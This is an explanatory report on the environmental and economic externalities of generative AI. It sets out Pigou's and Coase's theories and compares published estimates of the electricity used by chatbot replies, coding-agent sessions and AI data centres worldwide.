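# Environmental, economic and psychological externalities of generative AI: what is known and what remains unmeasured

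## External costs: what the term covers and how it applies to AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request, most familiarly through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. People use it because they expect to benefit, and companies supply it because they expect to profit. Some of the consequences fall on people outside that exchange, such as the neighbours of a data centre or workers in a trade that the software can perform. Others affect the users themselves, months or years later. Public debate tends to group pollution, power bills, lost jobs and fading skills together as "the costs of AI". Economists separate them because they differ in who bears them, whether they make society as a whole poorer, and what would remedy them.

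ChatGPT has reached a billion weekly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age population used an AI product, according to Microsoft figures in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

### Externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and that the price does not reflect. The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of external costs in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He described a person A who provides a paid service to B and incidentally helps or harms other people. A cannot collect payment from those who benefit, and those who are harmed cannot obtain compensation. The gas turbines that powered an AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, fit this description. The company is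 A, its customers are B, and the residents who breathe the exhaust are the other people.

Pigou wrote of a gap between the "private" and the "social" net product of an investment, meaning the return to the investor and the return to everyone. Textbooks usually state the same relation in terms of cost:

marginal social cost = marginal private cost + marginal external cost

"Marginal" here means "of one more unit". Suppose, with invented figures, that one more hour of computing costs a data-centre operator $10, and that the exhaust from generating the power does $3 of damage to the neighbours' health. The social cost of the hour is then $13. A customer who values the hour at $12 will still buy it at a price between $10 and $12. Buyer and seller gain $2 between them, the neighbours lose $3, and society ends up $1 poorer. If the customer instead values the hour at $15, the sale leaves society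 $2 better off even after the damage.

Pigou's remedy was a tax, which in its standard form equals the external damage. A $3 tax would raise the operator's cost to $13, so the customer willing to pay $12 would drop out and the one willing to pay $15 would stay. An external cost is therefore a reason to reduce an activity, but only sometimes a reason to stop it. Without a reasonable estimate of the damage, a government could as easily set the tax too high as too low.

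Externalities can be positive. Pigou's examples include a lighthouse that guides ships from which nobody can conveniently collect a toll, and a lamp at a private door that also lights the street. He thought scientific research was the most important case, because it leads in unexpected ways to discoveries of great practical use and the researcher captures little of their value. *Externalities*, an International Monetary Fund primer by Helbling, concludes that markets produce too much of a good with external costs and too little of a good with external benefits, which is why governments tax polluters and subsidise basic research. AI may have similar external benefits. If a laboratory uses a model to make a discovery and publishes it, people who never paid for the model gain. An account of AI's externalities that left out either the benefits or the costs would be lopsided.

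### Coase's reply: bargaining

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected to the habit of asking only how to restrain the party that does the harm. He pointed out that the problem is reciprocal, since protecting a neighbour from a firm imposes a cost on the firm. What matters is which harm is greater, and he argued that the parties can often settle this themselves, whatever the law prescribes.

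His example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's unfenced land and trample a crop worth $1 a ton. The first steer destroys one ton a year, the second two more and the third another three. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3, and he will keep it only if it earns more than $3 above its other costs. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of the third steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. The third steer costs him $3 under either rule, so the herd comes out the same size and the law affects only which of the two men is richer.

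Bargaining can also shrink the harm. Coase imagined a field that yields a crop worth $12 at a cost of $10, a net gain of $2, while the cattle do $3 of damage to it. A rancher who must pay for that damage would rather pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted. Society then loses the $2 gain from farming instead of $3 of crops. Measuring the damage to people who carry on as before can therefore overstate the social cost if they have a cheaper way to avoid the damage.

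All of this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When smoke affects a vast number of people, those costs can easily exceed the gains from a deal. Coase named direct regulation as one alternative, such as a rule that factories must fit smoke-preventing devices. Helbling adds that bargaining needs clearly defined property rights and no uncertainty, and that the atmosphere does not meet these conditions because nobody owns it and everybody uses it. A single landowner beside a new data centre might negotiate over noise. Thousands of people downwind of a turbine would struggle to negotiate, and the billions affected by carbon dioxide have no practical way to do so.

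### Pecuniary effects

Some effects, which economists call pecuniary, reach third parties only through market prices or wages. For example, when city-dwellers buy second homes in a village, house prices rise and young villagers can no longer afford to stay. Sellers gain what buyers lose from the higher prices, and the newcomers have not damaged anyone's house or health.

Pigou considered this issue in relation to the technology disputes of his day. Towns that owned gasworks resisted electric lighting because it would reduce the value of the gas plant, and canal companies had once opposed the railways on similar grounds. Some writers held that society should count the old producers' losses as part of the cost of the new method. Pigou called this "a somewhat specious fallacy". If competition from electricity lowers the price of gas, customers save what the gas company loses. If customers switch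 to electricity altogether, they do so because it costs less than the running cost alone of making gas, so they save at least as much as the gas company loses in earnings. Pigou conceded that fear of obsolescence might discourage investors from building expensive plant, but he judged that protecting old plant would do more harm, because it would keep inferior methods in use and slow the invention of better ones.

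The same reasoning applies to AI. A translator who used to charge $100 for a document may now get $60, because the client could use a chatbot instead. The translator is $40 worse off and the client is $40 better off. This is a transfer between them, without the net loss that occurs when exhaust damages someone's lungs.

However, the argument compares only total gains and losses, not who bears them. A $20 rise in the monthly power bill may seriously hurt a pensioner and barely benefit a generating company's shareholders, but the two sums still cancel. Whether the outcome is fair is a separate, legitimate political question that calls for different remedies. A tax on AI use to protect the translator's fee would discourage uses that are worth more than they cost, whereas income support or retraining would help the translator directly.

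Real cases also tend to mix transfers with true social losses. Pigou's cancellation assumes competitive markets in which displaced resources soon find other work. If a worker loses a job to AI and spends six months unemployed, the lost output is a social loss on top of the transfer, because nobody else gains it. Any part that AI has played in the recent employment gap between young workers in exposed occupations and their peers could therefore include both. The effect of data centres on power bills is mixed in another way. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that data centres can raise prices if utilities must build new infrastructure for them and they do not cover the expense, but can lower prices if the existing network has room to spare and the utility can spread its costs over more sales. When other customers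 pay for lines built to serve a data centre, its operator is buying electricity for less than it costs to supply. This mispricing, much like the $3 of exhaust, leads to overuse as well as unfairness.

### Internalities

An internality is a cost that a person's choice imposes on their future self and that they fail to take into account. In the usual example, smoking, the smoker's later illness is an internality if the smoker did not consider it, while the smoke that others breathe is an externality. With AI, the typical worry is lost skill. A student who has a chatbot write an essay gets the grade this week but misses practice whose benefits would have appeared only years later.

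Traditional economic theory assumes that people weigh all the costs to themselves before they choose, so whatever a user gives up, the convenience must have been worth it. Behavioural economists dispute this. People often give too much weight to immediate rewards relative to later ones, a tendency known as hyperbolic discounting, and they may not know what the later costs will be. They can also underestimate benefits. For example, a learner might use an AI tutor too little because they expect it to help less than it would.

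An internality is harder to demonstrate than a harm, because a researcher has to show both that the loss occurs and that the user did not foresee it or gave it too little weight. An accountant who lets mental arithmetic lapse because a spreadsheet does it better has lost a skill but may have chosen wisely. A fall in test scores after students use a chatbot would establish a loss, but not whether the students had misjudged it.

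### How AI systems use energy, and the units

Training builds a model from data. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 calculations (1 followed by 26 zeros), and that the final training run of one such model, xAI's Grok 4, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Developers use many times as much computing on experiments and on models they never release. Inference is the running of a finished model to answer a request, and a chatbot reply takes about 100 trillion calculations. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 100-word prompt is roughly 130 tokens. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many model calls and tool uses after one human instruction. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes software, is an example. Agents take in longer inputs, produce longer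 outputs and use substantially more energy than chatbots.

A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy, and a watt-hour (Wh) measures an amount of energy. A 10-watt bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour and about 0.8 Wh in five minutes. Ostrovsky's estimate for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is around 0.6 Wh, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. An average American household uses about 29,000 Wh a day, or 29 kilowatt-hours (kWh). It would have to send about 480 such messages a day to add 1% to that. Terawatt-hours (TWh) are more convenient for whole countries and industries. One TWh is a billion kWh, enough to supply about 94,000 of those households for a year. Analysts rate large data centres and power stations in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. One gigawatt of continuous demand uses 8.76 TWh a year.

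The external cost of a data centre's electricity use is any cost that the price leaves out, such as damage from pollution that no one is charged for. The electricity use is not in itself an externality, because the operator pays for the electricity. Two data centres that use the same number of kilowatt-hours can have very different external costs.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI use being studied. Every estimate of an effect depends on one, even if it is unstated. A chatbot message may reduce overall electricity use if it replaces an hour's work at a desktop computer, but a message sent out of idle curiosity increases it. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened had the message not been sent, so they have to find a substitute for comparison, and a poor choice can reverse the result.

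Pigou gave an early example in discussing mothers who did factory work around the time of childbirth. He believed the work injured their children's health, yet some statistics linked it with no more infant deaths, or even with fewer. He explained that in districts where many mothers worked in factories, families whose mothers stayed at home were likely to be even poorer, and their greater poverty might do more harm than the factory work. The right comparison was therefore with the same families, equally poor, but without the factory work.

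Data on AI can mislead in the same way. Ostrovsky notes that states with a high concentration of data centres, such as Virginia, often had smaller rises in electricity prices between 2020 and 2025 than the national average. This does not show that data centres held prices down, because the relevant comparison is with Virginia as it would have been without them, and the rest of the United States is at best a rough substitute. Similarly, if heavy users of chatbots turn out to be lonelier than other people, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought out the chatbots.

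A randomised experiment is the best way to estimate how an AI tool affects its users. Researchers decide by chance who uses the tool, so that on average the two groups differ in nothing else. The method works far less well for externalities, which fall on people outside the transaction. If an experimenter withheld chatbots from half of a group of Virginians, both halves would still share the same grid and breathe the same air. To study effects on electricity bills, pollution and employment, researchers mostly have to compare places, occupations or periods and argue that the comparison is fair.

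A counterfactual also needs a definite scope. Sending one message fewer would save the electricity used for that reply, but not the energy already spent on training. A world without generative AI would use neither, and would have fewer data centres. Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh is an average over all messages that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it is higher than the saving from not sending one message.

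## Electricity used by one chatbot reply and by one agent task

Published figures for an ordinary chatbot reply now range from about 0.24 to 0.6 Wh, largely because they include different things. Estimates for one agent task or working session are far less settled. They range from about 40 Wh to several hundred and depend on assumptions about commercial models that outsiders cannot check.

### Calculating the energy of a reply

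Outsiders cannot meter a commercial chatbot, but they can estimate its energy use from the power that a server draws and the speed at which it produces text. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, did this for openly available models, whose speed anyone can test. All of them work for Microsoft, which sells AI services. Their formula for the present-day case is:

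energy per query (Wh) = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × node power (kW) × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

A node is one server, which in their main case holds eight Nvidia H100 chips and can draw up to 10.2 kW. Busy servers draw about 70% of the maximum on average, or 7.14 kW. Dividing the output tokens by the tokens per second gives the seconds of server time a reply uses. The 3.6 converts kilojoules (kilowatts multiplied by seconds) to watt-hours, since one watt-hour is 3.6 kilojoules. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 20%.

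If a server produces 2,300 tokens a second for all its users together, a reply of 300 tokens, or about 225 words, takes up 0.13 seconds of its time. At 7.14 kW, that uses 0.93 kilojoules, or 1.12 kilojoules (0.31 Wh) with the overhead.

This matches the central estimate of Oviedo and colleagues, who reached theirs by simulation. They drew 10,000 random combinations of reply length, server power and PUE, and calculated the corresponding speed from Nvidia's published benchmarks. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), the median was 0.31 Wh and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Much of that spread comes from reply length, which varied almost fivefold across the middle half of the simulated queries.

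The formula counts only the energy used to generate output. A model first processes the prompt (prefill), then writes its reply one token at a time (decoding). In ordinary chat, decoding uses most of the energy. When Oviedo and colleagues also counted a 500-token prompt, the median changed by at most 6.5%. With a 5,000-token prompt, prefill used more energy than generating a short reply. Leaving out the prompt therefore works for chat but not for agents, whose inputs are many times longer.

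### Why serving many users at once lowers the figure

A server reaches thousands of tokens a second only by batching, or processing many users' requests at once. For each token it writes, the server must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. One fetch can serve every request in the batch, so a fuller batch produces many more tokens for little extra power.

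Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured this effect on a server with two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, running the open model Qwen3.8-27B. With one request arriving each second, the server drew 1,185 watts and generated 401 tokens a second; with sixteen, it drew 1,375 watts and generated 1,494. Power rose by 16% while output almost quadrupled, so the energy per token fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules. When the same server worked through mathematics problems one at a time, each token took about 30 joules, about 32 times as much as at full load.

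Many early estimates left out batching, including Alex de Vries's much-quoted 2023 figure of 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT query. That is about nine times the median found by Oviedo and colleagues, who conclude that figures based on small or unoptimised set-ups overstate the energy use of large-scale services by 4 to 20 times. The low end of that range comes from the open model DeepSeek-R1, for which the International Energy Agency estimated about 2.25 Wh and Oviedo and colleagues get 0.63 Wh. The high end comes from the smaller Mixtral 8x22B, for which the agency estimated 1.25 Wh and they get 0.06 Wh.

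Part of that gap probably reflects gains in efficiency rather than error in the earlier estimate. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because of changes to the models. Their figure of 0.24 Wh for May 2025 implies about 8 Wh a year earlier, well above de Vries's estimate of 2.9 Wh for ChatGPT. That estimate is much too high for a short reply today, but Google's figures give little reason to think it was too high in 2023.

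### What the figures for a short reply include

Google's 0.24 Wh is the only prominent figure that comes with a description of how the company measured it. Elsworth and colleagues, who all work at Google, identified every model behind the Gemini app, including those that classify and route prompts. They traced each model to the machines that ran it and measured the power at those machines' power supplies. They also recorded how long each machine was idle, added the data centre's overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06, and idle machines and overhead accounted for 0.02 each.

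The choice of what to count made a large difference. When the same team counted only the active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the estimate fell to 0.10 Wh. Many earlier measurements had a similarly narrow scope. In the server that Luo and colleagues metered, readings from the AI chips alone missed 41 to 45% of the electricity.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He gave no method and did not say what the number covers, so its closeness to the Google and Microsoft figures only weakly supports any of them. Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh figure is higher partly because it includes a share of the electricity used to develop the model. In an earlier 2025 estimate for Epoch AI, Josh You left out development and arrived at 0.3 Wh for a 500-token reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

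| Source | Figure | What it describes | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh, metered | Median text prompt to Gemini, May 2025 | AI chips, other processors and memory, idle machines, data-centre overhead | Training, data storage, outside networks, users' devices |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh, estimated | Median query to a large open model | A busy server and data-centre overhead | Training, idle servers, networking between servers |
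| Altman | 0.34 Wh, method unknown | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ostrovsky | 0.6 Wh, estimated | 100-word message to a free chatbot | The reply and a share of model development | Not itemised |

Google's median of 0.24 Wh is also calculated in an unusual way. Elsworth and colleagues worked out the average energy per prompt for each model in the app, ordered all the prompts by their model's average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The figure therefore hides any variation among the prompts that this model handled, and it would not change if the most demanding models in the upper half used twice as much energy. It can also fall sharply when a lighter model takes over the middle prompt, even if heavy users notice no difference. This could account for part of the 33-fold drop.

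Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of long or inefficiently served prompts would distort the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but total electricity use depends on the mean. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each, which is more than double their median of 0.31 Wh. About 31 percentage points of the increase come from an allowance for uneven demand through the day, spare servers and networking. The rest arises because long replies pull the mean above the median.

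Simon Couch, a software developer, writes in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) that the companies publish their figures without stating how many tokens went in or came out, which model replied, or whether the figures include web searches. Without those details, nobody can scale the figures up to a different kind of use.

### Long reasoning answers

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps count as output tokens. For queries with a median output of 5,000 tokens, Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.91 Wh, about 13 times their figure for an ordinary reply. The middle half of their results falls between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. The estimate is probably too low for the longest answers. Servers slow down as the text gets longer, but their benchmarks stop at about 4,000 output tokens and they assumed constant speed beyond that point.

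A small share of such queries can use most of the electricity. If one query in ten were this long, a billion queries would use 1.7 gigawatt-hours instead of 0.73, and the long queries would account for roughly 60% of the total. The median energy per query would barely change.

Luo and colleagues compared the same model with its "thinking" mode on and off. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, thinking raised the average output from about 6,000 to 10,500 tokens and the energy from 50 to 87 Wh per problem. The energy per token stayed the same to within 1%, so the increase came entirely from the extra text. These totals are far above 3.91 Wh because the server handled one problem at a time. They are closer to what a person running the model privately would use than to what a busy commercial service would.

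Later tokens may use more energy than earlier ones. A model processes each new token using all the preceding text, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, fitted a formula with a term for this effect to measurements of 13 open models on H100 chips. They then applied it to published test results for a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B. As the output grew sixfold, from about 2,000 to 12,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 3% to 46% and estimated energy use rose 25-fold.

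Batching may explain why Luo's meters showed no such rise. Users in a batch share the work of fetching the parameters, but the server has to fetch each user's earlier text separately. On a server with a single user, fetching the parameters is most of the work, so the growing text adds little, but it matters much more on a busy server. Extra length may therefore increase electricity use especially sharply in the large data centres where a short reply uses the least.

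### How agents accumulate tokens

Each of an agent's model calls builds on the ones before it. The model might first output a command to list the files in a folder. The user's computer runs the command and sends back the result, which the model uses to generate its next step. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each request has to include the whole conversation so far: the instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, every file the agent has opened and every result it has received. When Couch opened Claude Code, the built-in instructions and tool descriptions came to nearly 20,000 tokens before any user input.

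The amount of text the model reads therefore grows much faster than the number of steps it takes. In an invented example, an agent starts with a context (the text it has to take into account) of 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step. At the fiftieth step, its context is 118,000 tokens long, and it has read 3.45 million tokens over all fifty steps. If the job takes a hundred steps, the total is 11.9 million, more than three times as much for twice the steps.

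Providers avoid much of this work by caching. When the model first processes a piece of text, it computes intermediate results for each token. The provider stores these, and at the next step the model reads them instead of recomputing them. Tokens handled this way, called cached tokens, skip prefill, but the model still has to read each cached token's stored results for every new token it writes. An agent that writes 400 tokens with 150,000 tokens of cached context makes about 60 million of these reads.

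Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much energy caching saves. They took the median request to GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which has a context of 68,000 tokens, of which 63,000 are cached, and an output of 247 tokens. On an open model with 8 billion parameters, this request would use 0.50 Wh without caching and 0.19 Wh with it. Caching would remove 93% of the prefill energy, but the request would still use 4.8 times as much energy as one with only the 5,000 new tokens as input, which would use 0.04 Wh. Leading commercial models are much larger than the one in this estimate, so the ratios are more informative than the watt-hours. A single agent task can involve dozens of such requests.

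### Estimates from users' own logs

Claude Code saves a record on the user's computer of how many tokens each request used. Several users have converted these records into energy estimates. The token counts are reliable if the user removes duplicate entries, but the energy per token is an assumption.

Couch started from an Epoch AI estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 tokens of input. Couch then assumed that the energy used by each type of token is proportional to Anthropic's price for it, so an output token uses five times as much as a new input token, and a cached token a tenth as much. On that basis, a million cached tokens use 39 Wh and a million output tokens use 1,950 Wh. Couch's median session involved 24 requests and 592,000 tokens, and used an estimated 41 Wh. The estimate for a median working day, with two or three agents running side by side for several hours, was about 1,300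 Wh.

Couch describes this as napkin math, and prices reflect business strategy as well as energy. As a rough check, Couch scaled the result up using Anthropic's revenue of around $10 billion a year and got about 85 megawatts for all of the company's inference, which is consistent with Josh You's independent estimate of more than 80 megawatts.

Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports a larger log in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. In eight weeks from the end of May 2026, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cached text that the agent was rereading, and only 0.4% were output. Hausfather estimates that this work used 170 kWh of electricity, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. The central estimate equals about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's figure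 for a chatbot prompt.

The range comes from using three published methods of converting tokens into energy and different assumptions about cached tokens. The central case assumes that a cached token takes 10% of the energy of a new one, again because Anthropic charges 10% of the price for it. The alternatives are 1% and 25%. Almost all the tokens are cached, so this ratio strongly affects the estimate. At Couch's rate of 39 Wh per million, the cached tokens alone would use about 120 kWh.

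One of the three methods comes from a white paper by John Bistline and colleagues at Watershed, a company that sells sustainability software. They propose a standard way for businesses to account for their AI use, including both electricity and emissions. The Climate Brink reports that they estimate 50 to 500 Wh for an agent workflow of 5 to 50 calls to a leading model, and thousandths of a watt-hour for a simple text-classification task. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, just above their range for agents, and involved more than a hundred calls.

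*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) shows how much estimates of an agent's electricity use depend on the treatment of cached tokens. It covers ten weeks of Claude Code use by one engineer, totalling 0.99 billion tokens over 42 sessions. Cached reads made up 94.8% of those tokens. The cached text per call grew from 70,000 to 372,000 tokens over a session because the agent carried material from earlier tasks into later ones.

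They then ran the log through two estimators. EcoLogits, an open tool, calculates the AI chips' energy use from output tokens alone and gave about 10 kWh. Their own estimator also counts the energy used to read the cached context and gave about 250 kWh. In the log's typical request, the model wrote 389 tokens with 153,355 tokens of cached context. EcoLogits estimates that this request used 0.71 Wh, while the new estimator gives 11.5 Wh. If the provider had processed the cached text from scratch, the new estimate would have been 30.1 Wh.

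The lower number is hard to defend because it would be the same whether the agent had ten pages or a thousand in its context. Vartziotis and colleagues also tested three open models and found that the time taken to write each token grew almost in proportion to the length of the context. But the higher number may be too high. Consulting the context accounts for 90% of their estimator's total (before data-centre overhead), and they calibrated that part on requests with only 500 tokens of input. Substituting the energy that an H100 uses to read memory at full power cuts the total by more than two-thirds on one interpretation and by 7% on another. They place their own figures at or towards the high end of the plausible range. The models' sizes are also unknown, and the same estimator gives anything from 105 to 585 kWh depending on the size assumed.

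These results suggest that Hausfather's range of 70 to 330 kWh is too narrow. Scaled by token count, the two estimators would give roughly 30 and 800 kWh for Hausfather's eight weeks. The scaling is crude because the two people used different models and had different context lengths, but the uncertainty is clearly greater than the factor of two that Hausfather gives. Each log also comes from a single heavy user whose electricity use was not metered, and Hausfather acknowledges being an extreme case. The logs are useful for studying how agents consume tokens, but not for estimating an average user's electricity use.

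Starting every task in a fresh session would probably save energy. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that it would have cut the engineer's energy use by about 60%. This is an upper limit, because an agent that starts afresh may have to make extra calls to recover information it needs.

### Metered agents on open models

Researchers can measure an agent's electricity use directly if they run an open model on their own hardware. Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real software faults. The server used an average of 2,989 kilojoules (about 830 Wh) per task, more than many refrigerators use in a day. This figure excludes data-centre overhead.

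The power readings partly explain why the agent used so much electricity. The two AI chips drew about 800 watts while the model was writing and about 150 watts while the agent ran a test or a command, but the rest of the server kept working, so its power draw stayed high. Steps also tended to take longer as the context grew. Overall, the agent used 58 joules per output token, 63 times as much as the same server used when answering many short conversations at once.

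A commercial provider would use less than 830 Wh with the same model, because it can fill the gaps with other customers' requests. Luo's figures imply that an average task produced about 51,000 output tokens. At the server's best rate of 0.92 joules per token, those would take only 13 Wh. No provider could get that low, since the best rate applies to short conversations and an agent's long context takes extra energy and memory. The true figure for this model on a busy server probably lies between 13 and 830 Wh. This wide interval includes Couch's 41 Wh and most of the range from Bistline and colleagues, so the metered evidence does not contradict the estimates from logs.

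### Energy per successful task

A figure per call or per token says little about an agent that fails. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, give the example of an agent that failed twice at a reasoning problem and finished on the third attempt. The three attempts used about 487 joules over 21 model calls. The average per call was an unremarkable 23 joules, and counting only the attempt that worked would have left out two-thirds of the energy. They propose a different measure:

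energy per successful goal = energy of all attempts at all goals ÷ number of goals achieved

Energy per success equals the average energy per task divided by the success rate. A model that averages 10 Wh per task and succeeds half the time uses 20 Wh per success.

Measuring energy per success can reverse a ranking. Panigrahy and colleagues ran four open models through 30 conversations that required the use of tools. Granite 8B used less energy per conversation than gpt-oss 20B (1,860 joules against 2,223), but it finished every conversation without solving any, so its energy per success is undefined. The gpt-oss model solved 78% and used 2,834 joules per success. In rankings of three other set-ups across seven kinds of goal, switching to energy per success changed the winner in 6 of 14 cases.

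The study also tested whether agents used less energy per success than single model calls. If an agent takes ten times the energy of a single call, it can use less energy per success only if it succeeds more than ten times as often, which is impossible unless the single call succeeds less than 10% of the time. In all 41 comparisons where both approaches succeeded reasonably often, the agent used more energy per success, from 1.8 to 51 times as much. With one model, the agent solved 45 of 50 school mathematics problems, while single calls solved 48 and used about a fifth of the energy per success.

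The exception was a calculation that models rarely get right in text. Using a single call per attempt, one model solved it in 3 of 30 attempts. As an agent, the same model passed the calculation to a calculator program and used 4% as much energy per correct answer as it did with single calls.

The experiments covered 11,621 goals, mostly short ones on small machines, and the agents retried only after technical errors, without checking their own answers. The figures in joules also can't be compared with Google's in watt-hours, because Panigrahy and colleagues subtracted the power the machines draw when idle. The results therefore apply more to using an agent for a question that a chatbot could answer than to software projects, which no single reply can complete. For that kind of work, an agent has to be compared with another agent or with a person.

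Applying the measure to commercial agents would require energy data that the providers hold. Panigrahy and colleagues ran one model through a remote service and could meter only the computer that sent the requests, so they could not say which approach used less energy overall. According to The Climate Brink, Anthropic had published no energy figures per prompt or per token as of August 2026. Trellis, a sustainability news site, reported advice that businesses ask AI providers how much energy they use per token and in which region the model runs.

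## Data-centre electricity worldwide and the share that is AI

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of global demand (Spencer and Singh, 2026, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*). That was 17% more than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3% (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). Data centres in the United States used 224 TWh of the total, those in China 117 TWh and those in Europe 72 TWh. Because data centres cluster, they use 20 to 30% of all electricity in some states and metropolitan areas.

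Spencer and Singh's central projection for 2030 is about 950 TWh, or around 3% of world demand. Data centres would account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity use over the period. All these totals include email, video streaming, banking and everything else that runs on servers, so AI's share has to be estimated separately.

### What counts as an AI-focused data centre

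Spencer and Singh separate AI by type of site. They define an AI-focused data centre as one with large numbers of servers with accelerators, specialised chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Electricity use at these sites grew by 50% in 2025. They expect it to more than triple by 2030, to around 465 TWh, which implies just under 155 TWh in 2025. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the same agency, adds that conventional data centres will use 40% more electricity by 2030. Working backwards from that growth rate leaves about 140 TWh for the AI-focused sites in 2025.

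AI-focused data centres therefore use roughly 150 TWh a year, or 30% of data-centre electricity and 0.5% of all electricity. On that estimate, their use grew by about 50 TWh in 2025, more than two-thirds of the sector's growth.

However, the category describes equipment rather than its use. An AI-focused site contains ordinary processors, storage and cooling equipment, and Ostrovsky notes that less than half of its power goes to the AI chips. Accelerators also run scientific simulations and older kinds of AI, such as the systems that recommend videos. Conversely, some AI runs in conventional data centres, or on phones and in cars. Nobody can calculate the net effect from public data, because operators' environmental reports do not separate AI from other work (de Vries-Gao, 2025, *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*). The 150 TWh is a reasonable guide to the scale of AI's electricity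 use, but generative AI probably accounts for less.

The research company Gartner counts servers instead of sites. It estimates that AI-optimised servers will use 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026, as reported in IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026). Gartner expects data centres to use 565 TWh in total that year, so the AI servers would use about 175 TWh.

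### Estimating from the top down: chips and servers

Analysts who want a figure for AI alone can start from the hardware. They count the chips or servers that manufacturers have shipped, multiply by the power each one draws, and adjust for how hard the machines work. Spencer and Singh use a version of this method for all data centres. For each type of server, they calculate:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

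Utilisation is the share of a server's computing capacity that is in use. They then add the electricity used by storage and network equipment and multiply the total by PUE to cover cooling and other overheads.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has a million AI servers, each drawing 10 kW at most and 2 kW when idle. At 60% utilisation, a server averages 6.8 kW. With a PUE of 1.3, the servers and their supporting equipment draw 8.8 GW and use 77 TWh a year. At 40% utilisation, they use 59 TWh.

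This method covers all the work the machines do, whether or not companies report it. Market-research firms track shipments closely, because few companies make the chips. The weak point is utilisation, which operators rarely publish. Spencer and Singh take their utilisation rates, idle power and server lifetimes from estimates for the United States and apply them worldwide. Confusing capacity with consumption would cause a much bigger error than these assumptions do. The world's data centres had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025 but drew about 55 GW on average, so assuming that they ran at full capacity would roughly double the estimate of their electricity use.

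De Vries-Gao's upper estimate of AI's carbon footprint in 2025 is about 2.4 times the lower one, and the ratio for water is the same. This suggests that most of the uncertainty comes from something common to both calculations, most likely the amount of electricity AI uses.

Still, the top-down figures are of similar size. Ostrovsky puts AI computing at tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The 150 TWh for AI-focused sites in 2025 equals an average of 17 GW, and Gartner's 175 TWh for 2026 equals 20 GW. The estimates may rely on overlapping data about the same chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

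### Estimating from the bottom up: queries

The alternative is to multiply the number of queries by the energy each one uses. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day use about 0.73 GWh. That is 0.27 TWh a year, or an average of 30 MW. A top-down figure of 20 GW is more than 600 times as large.

Spencer and Singh make more generous assumptions. They take 10 billion queries a day, which is roughly the number of internet searches worldwide and four times the number of prompts ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025. They assume 1 Wh for each, to allow for some heavier requests. The total is still only about 3.6 TWh a year, or 2 to 3% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

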